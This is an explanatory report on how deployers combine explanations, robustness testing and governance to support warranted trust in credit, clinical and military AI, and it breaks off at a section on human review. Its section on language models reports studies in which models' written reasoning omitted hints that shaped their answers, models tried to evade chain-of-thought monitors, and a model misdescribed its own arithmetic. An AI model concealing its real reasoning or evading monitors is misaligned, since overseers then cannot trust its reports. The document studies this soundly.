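# Explainability, robustness and ethical standards in high-stakes AI: how banks, hospitals and armed forces combine them

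## What trust in a high-stakes AI system means

Banks, hospitals and armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide who gets credit, which patients need urgent treatment and what counts as a military target. These uses are high-stakes because a wrong output can deprive someone of their health, liberty, livelihood or life. The organisation that uses a system is its deployer, as distinct from the supplier that built it. Deployers use three kinds of safeguard: explanations of what the system does, tests of whether it holds up under attack and in changed conditions, and ethical standards enforced through rules and oversight. Each safeguard can make a system more trustworthy, but it can also make people trust the system more without changing it, and outsiders may be unable to tell which has happened.

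Suppose a woman applies to her bank for a mortgage, and a loan officer refuses her because a scoring model puts her risk of default above the bank's cut-off. An officer who trusts the score too much will refuse her even when the credit file behind it lists someone else's unpaid debt. One who trusts it too little will go by his impression of her, and may lend to people who cannot repay or turn away people he dislikes.

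In a hospital, software checks patients' pulse, temperature and blood results and raises an alert when the pattern resembles sepsis. Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs, and a delay of hours in treating it can kill. A team that trusts the software too much may treat a patient for sepsis she does not have, or assume that a deteriorating patient is safe because there has been no alert. Too little trust usually results from false alarms. A nurse who has dismissed thirty of them may also dismiss a real alert.

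A military targeting system combines imagery with intercepted signals and nominates a building for attack, and an officer approves or rejects the nomination. If the officer approves by habit, a wrong nomination kills the family that lives there. If the officer rejects by habit, a rocket launcher that the system found stays in action, and analysts go back to sifting the same material by hand, more slowly and with errors of their own.

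### Models, language models and agents

All three systems contain a trained model, a mathematical function that turns inputs (an applicant's debts, a patient's pulse) into an output, often a number. Developers collect past cases with known outcomes, such as old loans and whether the borrowers repaid, and an algorithm adjusts the function's internal numbers, called parameters, until the outputs fit those outcomes well. A person can read a model with a dozen parameters like a points table, but not one with millions, and even the developers of such a large model may be unable to say why it gave an applicant a particular score. Because the model is fitted to past cases, its patterns hold for new ones only as far as they resemble the old ones. Someone at the bank or hospital also has to choose the threshold above which a score leads to a refusal or an alert.

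Developers train a large language model on a huge amount of text to predict the next word or word fragment, then train it further to follow instructions. The model can summarise a patient's notes or draft a letter refusing a loan. Its prose reads smoothly whether or not the content is correct, so fluency is poor evidence of accuracy.

An AI agent is a model, now usually a language model, connected to tools such as a database, an email account or a program that runs code. It works towards a goal that a person has set, using the result of each step to choose the next. People can accept or reject each credit score or sepsis alert, but with an agent they make much of that choice beforehand, when they decide what it may do without approval and who can stop it.

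### An attitude, a property and an act

In ordinary speech, "trust" means several things. Philosophers dispute what it is and how it relates to reliance, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* sets out rival accounts. Research on trust in machines mostly uses a simpler definition.

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that covered autopilots, ships' navigation and factory controllers, defines trust as an attitude, namely a person's expectation that someone or something will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose. It defines reliance as a behaviour. Lee and See borrow from social psychology the idea that beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only as far as circumstances allow. An operator may therefore trust an automatic controller but have no time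 to switch it on. Conversely, a nurse with twelve patients may act on an alert she doubts because she has no time to check it, and an observer who saw only her behaviour would wrongly conclude that she trusts the software.

Trustworthiness is a property of the system rather than the person, and a system has it if it reliably does what people rely on it to do. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) call an explicit or implicit expectation about a system's behaviour a contract, and a system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of keeping it. A credit model can keep the contract "ranks applicants correctly by risk" while breaking the contract "does not discriminate by race". The contract also includes the context, since a diagnostic model may do well on patients like those in its training data and badly on patients with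 rarer features. Saying that people trust a system is therefore incomplete without saying what they trust it to do and in what context.

People can trust systems that do not deserve it and distrust systems that do. Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. To test this, they propose measuring how much people trust a system, making the system worse or replacing its outputs with correct answers, and then measuring trust again. Trust is warranted to the extent that it changes with the system's quality. Their example of unwarranted trust is trust that comes from a polished interface. A well-funded project tends to have both a good interface and a good model, but a user whose confidence comes from the interface would stay confident if the model got worse.

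Under this definition, a sound system can attract unwarranted trust. This does no harm while the system stays sound, but if it deteriorates, its users have no reason to notice. The test is also hard to apply in practice, because a hospital cannot secretly degrade a live sepsis alarm to see whether its nurses notice. Researchers have to use simulations, where participants risk little, yet under the same definition trust exists only when a person perceives a risk. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) builds on these definitions but acknowledges that they leave out much of how trust works between people, and between people and machines.

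In *What we don't understand about trust*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2013) challenges the common complaint that trust is in decline and that institutions must rebuild it. She calls more trust "a stupid aim", since the people who put their savings with the fraudster Bernard Madoff trusted him. She argues that people should instead aim to place and refuse trust intelligently, by asking whether someone is competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand. Competence and reliability apply readily to software, but honesty applies better to the supplier who reports the test results than to the model. An account of trustworthy AI that covers only the model therefore leaves out the supplier's honesty.

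### Following and overruling

For the user of a high-stakes AI system, the decision that ultimately matters is whether to accept an output. Appropriate reliance means accepting the output when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. The two possible errors are accepting a wrong output and overruling a right one.

| | The system is right | The system is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The person follows it** | Appropriate reliance: the septic patient gets antibiotics in time | Over-reliance: the bank refuses a borrower who would have repaid |
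| **The person overrules it** | Under-reliance: the nurse dismisses a true alert | Appropriate reliance: the officer rejects a nomination of a family home |

Lee and See use the established terms misuse for the upper right cell and disuse for the lower left. In one of their cases of misuse, the pilots of an Airbus A320 did not take over from the autopilot as it flew the aircraft into the ground. In another, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for many hours before running aground. Their example of disuse is paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

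A campaign to raise trust moves people from the bottom row to the top row in both columns. In an invented example, a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 900 are right, and staff who cannot tell the right ones from the wrong ones follow 80% of them. They act on 720 right recommendations and 80 wrong ones. After a training day that praises the system, they follow 95%, or 855 right and 95 wrong. The hospital or bank has gained 135 good decisions and 15 bad ones. If following a wrong recommendation does more than nine times the harm of overruling a right one, the extra trust has made matters worse. In general, a uniform rise in following helps only when *p* × *c* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, where *p* is the share of recommendations that are right, *c* is the harm from overruling a right one and *C* is the harm from following a wrong one. In targeting, where following a wrong recommendation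 may kill a household, a system can be right most of the time and still fail that condition.

Now suppose staff learn to spot most of the bad recommendations. They still follow 80% of the right ones but only 20% of the wrong ones, so they act on 720 right recommendations and 20 wrong ones. That is 60 fewer errors, but the total they follow drops from 800 to 740, so a manager who measured success by how often staff accepted the system's recommendations would record a decline.

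The table simplifies. Overruling a wrong output helps only if the person's own choice is better, and nobody knows which column applies when the decision is made. Sometimes nobody ever finds out. For example, a bank that refuses an applicant never learns whether she would have repaid.

People cannot see the columns, so they need cues that track them. Lee and See describe three properties of trust that good cues would produce. Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Resolution is whether trust changes when capability changes; someone who trusts a system that is right 60% of the time about as much as one that is right 95% of the time has poor resolution. Specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment, as when a doctor trusts an alert on the general ward but doubts it on the maternity ward. Experiments are needed to show whether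 explanations or human review bring people closer to this kind of trust.

### Three layers and their questions

The same review sorts the information that can support trust under three headings: performance (what the automation does), process (how it does it) and purpose (why its designers built it, and whether operators use it as the designers meant). The safeguards that deployers now use match these headings fairly well, and this report treats each of the three as a layer.

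The explanation layer provides the reasons for a model's output. Explainability is easy to confuse with interpretability, which is how well a person can understand a model's inner workings. Explainability is how well someone can explain a particular output to a person, whether or not anyone understands those workings. For example, a bank may give a refused applicant three main reasons even though no one there can follow the model's arithmetic. Such reasons are usually a post hoc explanation, which a separate technique produces after the output. These explanations vary in faithfulness, the degree to which they match what the model actually computed. Jacovi and colleagues argue that even a faithful explanation supports warranted trust only if the person understands the model's true reasoning and already has some idea of what sound reasoning on the matter looks like. A layperson without that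 idea cannot use a diagnostic model's reasoning to judge whether to trust it, however simple the model is.

Engineers test whether a system is robust, meaning that its performance stays within stated limits when someone attacks its inputs, or when the inputs are noisy or come from new conditions. In adversarial testing, also called red-teaming, they deliberately search for inputs or situations that make the system fail. They also look for distribution shift, a difference between the data used to build a model and the data it receives in use, which can arise when a hospital has older patients or an economy is in recession. A person can trust a system because of its test record without understanding it, much as patients trust a surgeon with a long run of good results. But Jacovi and colleagues point out that this is really trust in the evaluation. For that trust to be warranted, the test cases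 have to resemble future cases, conditions must not drift, and the score has to measure what matters. The last condition is difficult for fairness, which has several formal measures that no single system can satisfy together.

Ethical governance is the set of roles, rules, records and powers by which an organisation decides whether and how it should use a system, and who answers for that use. It includes validation, a check by people other than the developers that a model is sound and performs as claimed for its use. In some fields it also includes an assurance case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use in a stated setting. A hospital could build a well-explained and thoroughly tested model that predicts which patients will be unprofitable to treat, and neither the explanation nor the tests would give it a reason to stop. Governance also sets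 the contract, which states what the system must do, for whom, and with how much error. Without that contract, there is no definite claim for the other two layers, explainability and robustness, to support.

### How the three came to be named together

In April 2019, the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, a panel appointed by the European Commission, published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The guidelines define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. They leave lawfulness largely to existing law and develop the other two into seven requirements, including human oversight, technical robustness and safety, transparency, and accountability. Explanation appears as one of four ethical principles (the panel called it "explicability") and as part of transparency, but not as one of the three main components.

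That lower position makes some sense, because explanation addresses only part of what the panel asked for. Jacovi and colleagues treat each European requirement as a possible contract and list the explanatory methods that might serve it. They list none for fallback plans, auditability or redress to people the system has harmed.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its AI principles in May 2019. The five principles cover well-being; human rights; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. The last three correspond closely to the three layers, with one principle for each. In January 2023 the United States' National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework, which names seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. "Valid and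 reliable" is the base for the others, and "explainable and interpretable" is one of them. Governance appears separately, as a function that runs through all of an organisation's work on AI risk. None of the three documents is binding on its own, and it took further standards and laws to turn them into requirements that an auditor can check.

### What surveys of public trust measure

The largest recent survey is Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues' *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), which covered 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Its samples matched most national populations on age, gender and region. KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, partly funded the survey, but the University of Melbourne team states that it worked independently. Of the respondents, 46% were willing to trust AI, 35% were unwilling and 19% were neither.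 Willingness was highest for healthcare AI, at 52%. Willingness ranged by country from 25% in Finland to 79% in Nigeria. In the 17 countries that the team had also surveyed in 2022, willingness to rely on AI fell from 52% to 43%, while worry rose from 49% to 62%. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which draws on several surveys from 2024 to 2026, also describes growing nervousness, even though majorities in most countries think the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

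Such figures quickly lose precision when they are repeated. The university's own announcement, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, describes more than half of people as "unwilling" to trust AI, a total that is only possible if it includes the undecided.

A more basic limit is that respondents report an attitude towards a category of AI. O'Neill (2019), in *Trust and Accountability in a Digital Age*, accepts that ratings can help people place trust, but only if a representative sample is judging a standardised product. Gillespie and colleagues' sample is close to representative, but "AI in healthcare" covers good and bad products alike, so it is not standardised. They asked separately about generative AI, healthcare and human resources, but not about credit scoring or military targeting. Answers about AI in general are also a weak guide to how people behave with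 a particular machine. Lee and See cite an experiment in which the automation's reliability was held constant. People who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while the others detected 18.7%.

People's actions can also differ from what they tell pollsters. In the Times Higher Education interview *Onora O'Neill*, O'Neill remarked that people may say they do not trust hospital consultants but still want their operations, and are cross when these are delayed. Similarly, two thirds of respondents in the Melbourne survey use AI regularly, well above the share willing to trust it, and two in three employees admit to relying on its output without evaluating it. A fall in trust is also hard to interpret. The survey team suggests that experience has made people's reliance more considered. That may be right, but confirming it would also require a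 measure of how well the systems performed.

Four in five respondents also said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if it had assurance mechanisms such as reliability monitoring, human oversight or independent checks. The question does not distinguish effective mechanisms from those that merely exist, so a hospital can gain this extra trust by announcing an AI oversight board that has not yet met.

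## Explaining a model's output

When a bank refuses a mortgage because of a model's score, the applicant, the loan officer and the bank's regulator may each want a different explanation. The Financial Stability Institute (FSI), part of the Bank for International Settlements, works with financial supervisors. Its paper *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) draws the same distinction between explainability, which concerns a model's output, and interpretability, which concerns its inner workings. It adds that an interpretable model is also explainable, and that both properties are matters of degree.

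NIST, the US standards institute, uses the two terms in almost the opposite way. In its *AI RMF 1.0*, explainability concerns the mechanism that produced an output, and interpretability concerns what the output means in context. NIST (2021) had already argued, from experimental psychology, that interpreting an output means relating it to the system's purpose and the user's goals and values. A supplier that promises an "interpretable" model may therefore mean that people can read its mechanism or that its scores make sense to users, and a buyer should find out which. From here on, this report uses the FSI's definitions.

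### Models that people can read

Some models, such as scorecards that add up points, need no separate explanation because a person can follow the whole calculation. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives a scorecard that estimates the chance of a new arrest within three years of leaving prison. An algorithm chose which facts to count and how many points to give each. Being 18 to 24 at release adds one point, having two or more prior arrests adds another, and being 40 or older subtracts one. A 22-year-old with two prior arrests scores 2 if none of the card's other lines apply, which converts to a risk of 73.1%. A 45-year-old with no prior arrests scores −1, which converts to 11.9%.

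A small decision tree, or a list of rules, sorts people by a few if-then questions. Rudin's example has three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. The algorithm behind it, CORELS, searches for the list with the lowest value of

error rate + *λ* × number of rules

where *λ* is the price of complexity. At *λ* = 0.01, a further rule earns its place only if it cuts the error on the training data by at least one percentage point. On data from Broward County, Florida, these three rules had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, a proprietary risk score with more than 130 inputs that American courts use.

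An additive model learns a separate curve for each input from the data. It then takes a starting value and adds an amount for income, an amount for years in the job, and so on. The bank can plot each curve and read off how much any income contributes. The basic model cannot make a missed payment matter more when income is low, so developers sometimes add a term for a particular pair of inputs.

A model from one of these families can still be hard to read. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can keep track of only about seven rules at once, and a tree with 200 conditions far exceeds that.

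### Dividing up a prediction

Many deployers use models that nobody can read in this way and add a post hoc explanation. A global explanation describes how the model behaves overall, which is what developers and validators mostly need. A local explanation describes a single output, which is what a refused applicant needs. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is one of the methods that British financial firms use most, according to a survey by UK regulators that the FSI paper cites. It divides a prediction among the inputs. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) takes the rule for doing so from game theory, where Shapley values divide a team's winnings among its players.

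If an applicant has a low income and one missed payment, the model's estimate of her risk of default depends on which of these facts are included in its input.

| What the model knows | Estimated risk of default |
|---|---|
| Nothing about her | 10% |
| Low income only | 15% |
| Missed payment only | 25% |
| Both | 50% |

Together the facts raise the estimate by 40 percentage points. How much of the rise belongs to income depends on the order in which the facts arrive. If income comes first, it adds 5 points and the missed payment then adds 35. If the missed payment comes first, it adds 15 and income then adds 25. Shapley's rule takes the average over both orders:

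- Low income: ½ × 5 + ½ × 25 = 15 points
- Missed payment: ½ × 35 + ½ × 15 = 25 points

For a model with *n* inputs, the share of input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

S is a set of inputs other than *i*, |S| is the number of inputs in it, and v(S) is the average prediction when the model has only those inputs. The sum runs over every such set. The fraction is the proportion of orderings of all the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before *i*. With two inputs, S is either empty or contains the other input, and the fraction is ½ in both cases.

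The shares add up to 50 (10 + 15 + 25). But the two facts together raise the risk by 20 points more than the sum of their separate effects, and Shapley's rule assigns half of that surplus to each. This equal split is a convention that doesn't correspond to anything in the model.

Lundberg and Lee justify Shapley values with a theorem. Among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of contributions from the inputs, only Shapley values have three properties: the contributions add up to the prediction, a missing input contributes zero, and an input's contribution never falls when the model changes so that the input has more effect. The theorem does not show whether a person deciding what to do next needs numbers with those properties.

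An exact calculation is rarely practical. Twenty inputs form more than a million sets, and *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the number of inputs grows. Software therefore estimates the values, often assuming that the inputs vary independently. To estimate what the model would predict without an applicant's age, it may replace her age with other customers' ages, which can create a record of a 19-year-old with 25 years in the same job. The model's predictions for such impossible records then affect the explanation of the applicant's result.

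### What would have changed the decision

A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to the inputs that would have reversed a decision. Software finds one by searching for the nearest set of inputs that would produce the opposite decision, usually holding fixed whatever an applicant cannot change, such as age.

Suppose the bank refuses anyone whose risk is above 20% and, for simplicity, that removing a bad fact has the same effect on the estimate as not knowing it. Without the missed payment, the applicant's risk would be 15% and the bank would lend. With a better income but the same missed payment, the risk would be 25% and the bank would refuse. Only the missed payment decides the outcome, although SHAP assigns 15 of the 40 points to income.

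What the applicant would need to change depends on the bank's cut-off. At 30%, removing either fact would get her the loan, while at 12% she would need to remove both. The SHAP values are 15 and 25 in either case, because they describe how her estimate came to differ from the average, regardless of the cut-off. An applicant who read them as advice and spent a year raising her income could apply again and still be refused.

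Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that counterfactuals may suit laypeople better than technical accounts. They give the example of a mortgage that the bank would have approved if the applicant's average debt had been 15% lower. Rudin objects that the smallest change that would reverse the decision differs from person to person. One applicant can easily pay off £1,000, while another would find it easier to wait a year, and the software needs some scale for comparing the two.

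### Local imitations and heat maps

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) builds a small model that approximates the large one near a single case, such as an applicant's file. The software makes many altered copies of the file, gets the large model's prediction for each, and gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original. It then fits the small model, a weighted sum of the file's features, to those predictions and reports the features with the largest coefficients as the reasons for the large model's prediction.

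The result depends on how much weight each file gets. The loan example has only four possible files. If the applicant's own file counts fully, the two that differ from it in one respect count half, and the one that differs in both counts a quarter, the best-fitting sum gives income about 18 points and the missed payment about 28. Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME's designers chose its weights by rule of thumb, and they derive weights that make the same procedure return Shapley values. This version, Kernel SHAP, is a common way to estimate Shapley values.

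For images, the usual post hoc explanation is a heat map (or saliency map), which colours the parts of the picture that seem to have mattered. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much a tiny change in each pixel's brightness would change the score for, say, pneumonia. These maps look speckled, so researchers devised variants. SmoothGrad averages the maps of several noisy copies of the image. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Grad-CAM uses the network's last convolutional layer, a late stage of processing, and produces broad patches. Guided Backpropagation discards negative values on the way back through the network, which produces crisp outlines.

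A heat map shows which parts of an image a model used, but not how the model used them. Rudin illustrates this with a picture of a dog, where the heat map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the one for "transverse flute".

### Checks of faithfulness

In August 2020, NIST proposed that an explanation should correctly reflect the process that generated the output, as Nextgov's *NIST Releases Core Principles to Judge ‘Explainable AI’* (2020) reported. This is hard for a bank to check when it uses SHAP on a complex model, because it has no true explanation to compare with SHAP's.

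Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, used two tests to check whether heat maps for image networks depend on what the network has learned. In the first, they replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and drew the maps again. Random parameters destroy what the network has learned, so a map that depends on it should change. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. This network did no better than chance on new images, and they compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

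When researchers randomised the network, gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed, as they should, but Guided Backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM did not. Their maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without any training. With Integrated Gradients, the shape of a bird stayed visible after several layers were randomised, even though the map's values no longer matched the original. A radiologist could easily take such a map as evidence that the network had analysed the lung, even though an edge detector would also outline the lung.

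Passing these tests is a minimum requirement, because a saliency map can change with the model's parameters and still misrepresent them. A method that fails the tests may also pass a revised version. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) describes a reformulated test, using pictures that combine several objects, that Guided Backpropagation passes.

Another approach is to check whether different methods agree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial firms, 21 of whom had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. One recalled a loan refusal where bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another. The researchers then ran six methods on four datasets. For a neural network that predicted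 COMPAS risk categories from seven inputs, ten of the fifteen pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on a German credit dataset with 20 inputs. On images, the rank correlation (where 1 is perfect agreement) was 0.90 between LIME and Kernel SHAP but 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. The researchers also asked practitioners how they settle such conflicts. In 86% of responses, practitioners described an arbitrary rule, such as using a favourite method, or said they did not know.

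Disagreement between explanation methods does not prove that any one of them is wrong, because they measure somewhat different things. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the methods agree more often. A bank that did so would have more consistent explanations, but it would still have to check them against the model, because agreement is little proof that they are correct.

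Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked whether an attribution lets people infer how a model behaves near a particular case, such as whether raising an input would raise the output or affect it at all. They proved that SHAP, Integrated Gradients and similar methods cannot guarantee a better answer than a coin toss once the model is moderately flexible, as neural networks are. SHAP compares an applicant with a background population, and a flexible model's predictions can vary in any way near her case without changing that comparison. For example, an applicant who earns £30,000 may get a positive attribution for income because people with that income default more than average. But the model's estimated risk may rise just above £30,000 before it falls, so a small pay rise would increase her estimated risk.

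That is a worst-case result, and the methods might work better on real models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tried the methods on both questions. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but on images every method was close to chance. The worst-case result does not apply to some cases, including linear models, for which these attributions are reliable.

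Correlated inputs are also hard to rank by importance. Income and monthly spending rise and fall together, so two equally accurate models may rely on different ones. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, proves that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. If the ranking is faithful to each model, the order will change when the bank retrains. Keeping the order fixed means misdescribing some of the models or leaving the two inputs unranked. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a related limit for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, but also shows that attributing the effect to the whole group avoids it.

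The FSI paper lists five limitations of explanation techniques. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Limitation | What it means | How it could affect a refused applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | The explanation does not match how the model decided | The letter cites income, but the model relied on the missed payment |
| Instability | A small change in the inputs produces a very different explanation | Two people with nearly identical files get different reasons |
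| Inability to generalise | An explanation does not hold for a wider population | The bank assumes that what mattered in her case matters for everyone |
| No ground truth | Nobody has an accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete | The bank cannot settle which of two methods is right |
| Misleading interpretations | A false explanation can look plausible | A sensible list of reasons hides a bad one, perhaps deliberately |

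### Should high-stakes decisions use only readable models?

Rudin concludes from weaknesses like these that deployers should stop explaining opaque models and use interpretable ones. She calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. She believes COMPAS is a black box only because it is secret, and that people could understand it if its owner published it.

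She first argues that "explanations must be wrong," because an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be a readable version of it, and the bank could discard the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the user cannot tell which. Even an explanation that matched every output could misstate how the model reached them. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. A second model could imitate the predictions fairly well using race, and so wrongly suggest that the system predicts an arrest because the person is black, when race was never an input.

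This is a strong objection to explanations that imitate a whole model, but a weaker one to narrower statements. "Without the missed payment, your estimated risk would have been 15%" leaves out nearly everything about the model, but the bank can confirm that the statement is exactly true by rerunning the model. Rudin also argues that people who cannot trust the explanation cannot trust the black box. That does not follow if they have other grounds for trust, such as a long record of good results under similar conditions.

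Rudin also points out that people often have to combine a score with facts outside it, which is hard when they cannot see what it includes. COMPAS scores, for example, do not reflect how serious the current offence is, and she suspects that many judges do not know this. Complicated models also make clerical mistakes more likely. If staff mistype 1% of the entries on a 130-entry form, about 73% of forms will contain an error, assuming the errors are independent. This risk is smaller for a bank whose data arrives automatically, although an automatic feed can still attach someone else's debt to a customer's file.

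Rudin denies that choosing a readable model generally means giving up much accuracy. She notes that a chart of this supposed trade-off from DARPA, the American defence research agency, has no units on its axes and no data behind it. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset. Because the team could interpret the results, it found errors in the data and improved its predictions significantly.

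For data in tables, such as credit files, later comparisons mostly support her. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Zschech, Weinzierl and colleagues report that they tested five kinds of additive model against six standard methods and found no strict trade-off. *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025), a later study by largely the same team, also disputes the assumption that black boxes predict better. *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2023) gives an example with 72 weather measurements that predict high-ozone days. It scores models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random high-ozone day above a random ordinary one. A model with one input reached 0.802. One with five inputs and no interactions between them reached 0.878, while another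 with 16 inputs reached 0.873.

*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) finds that additive models are competitive on tabular data, especially small datasets, but less accurate when the outcome depends mainly on interactions among many inputs. Small differences in accuracy can also matter, since one percentage point across 100,000 applications is 1,000 decisions.

Rudin's argument is harder to apply to images. A single pixel means nothing, so a scorecard of pixels would be no easier to read than a neural network. She acknowledges deep learning's large gains in image analysis but claims that developers can build in some interpretability without losing accuracy. One option is case-based reasoning, where a network compares parts of a new image with parts of earlier ones and displays the matches. A radiologist can inspect the matching patches but cannot see why the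 network treats them as alike, because a deep network still computes the similarity. The evidence that readable models are as accurate as opaque ones is therefore much stronger for lending than for radiology.

Rudin proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs as well. A weaker version would require suppliers to report the accuracy of interpretable alternatives. She expects resistance, because a company can hardly charge for a model made of three rules that fit on a card, and many organisations lack analysts who can build such models. In the FSI paper, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also want developers to justify a complex model against simpler ones. They differ from Rudin mainly over what to do when the complex model performs better. Rudin had not met a high-stakes problem that required a complete black box. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues expect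 that some will, and would permit one if it is "unambiguously and significantly better" and the bank adds other safeguards.

### When a language model explains itself

A large language model can write a fluent explanation of its own answer, but it generates that explanation like any other text, by choosing likely next words. Many newer models write intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that these steps need not be a record of the model's computation, even though they look like one to a reader.

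In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning discloses what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, and the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. The reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek's R1. For a bank, the equivalent would be a loan summary that omits a remark in the file that changed the model's recommendation.

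How well a model's written reasoning reveals what it did depends on the task. A model can use a simple hint without writing anything down. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) studied tasks that the model could not do without written steps. On those tasks, models could conceal what they were doing only with substantial help, such as detailed strategies that people had written for them. Written reasoning is therefore better evidence about a long calculation than about a quick judgement, and many decisions about a person's file are quick judgements.

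Attribution graphs explain an output by tracing the model's internal computation rather than relying on the model's own explanation. Researchers build a more readable substitute for the network, with components that respond to recognisable concepts, and trace which components influenced which others as the model processed one prompt. They then suppress a component in the original network to see whether the output changes as the graph predicts. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked how it had reached 95, the model's answer instead described the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

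The technique gave the researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. It also requires access to a model's parameters, which suppliers of proprietary models do not normally give to banks or hospitals. For now it is mainly a research method, and few deployers could use it to justify individual decisions.

### What a deployer can use today

For data in tables, a bank can build a scorecard or additive model first, then require any complex model to outperform it on data not used to build either. The test should include changed conditions, such as a recession, because an advantage that disappears under them doesn't justify giving up readability. If the complex model is only slightly better, the bank can use the readable one.

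If the complex model clearly outperforms the simpler one, the bank can decide what it wants to know and query the model directly, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. To find out whether a missed payment decided a case, staff change that entry, keep the rest of the file the same and rerun the model. To see how the estimate responds to income, they rerun the model with a range of incomes. The results describe the model's behavior exactly, but they do not show that a higher income would make this applicant more likely to repay.

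SHAP is still useful for summarizing which inputs pushed a score above or below the average, provided the bank states which population the average comes from. Staff should report correlated inputs as a group and retrain the model several times to check whether the ranking of inputs holds. They should also choose the explanation method before seeing its results, so that they can't pick the most convenient of several conflicting explanations.

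A hospital can use heat maps to look for faults across many images. Rudin cites a network that was using the word "portable" on X-rays, which labels the type of machine, and she accepts that even a post hoc explanation would have exposed this. Staff can confirm such a fault by covering the label and rerunning the model. A heat map on a single scan is much weaker evidence that the diagnosis is sound. Before relying on any heat-map method, the hospital or its supplier can run the randomisation tests of Adebayo and colleagues on the network the hospital uses.

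Deployers can restrict a language model to documents they supply and have it cite the passage behind each statement, so that staff can check the text against its source. If a language model drafts a refusal letter but a separate scoring model made the decision, the reasons in the letter must come from the scoring model. A language model given only the applicant's file and the refusal will write plausible reasons, but it has no access to the calculation that produced the score.

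Some models will still be less explainable than their use requires. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would allow exceptions only where the shortfall is limited, taking into account how risky the use is. In return, they would expect banks to test frequently whether outputs stay consistent, have humans oversee the model, and install automatic cut-outs that halt it in extreme conditions. Where an error could seriously harm customers or the bank, the bank should also be ready to withdraw the model quickly.

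## Whether explanations and human review lead to correct reliance

The FSI paper would let a bank use a model that falls short on explainability if, among other safeguards, people oversee it. Hospitals and armed forces likewise promise that a person has the final say. The case for relying on that person has four steps:

1. When the model is wrong, its explanation reveals the error.
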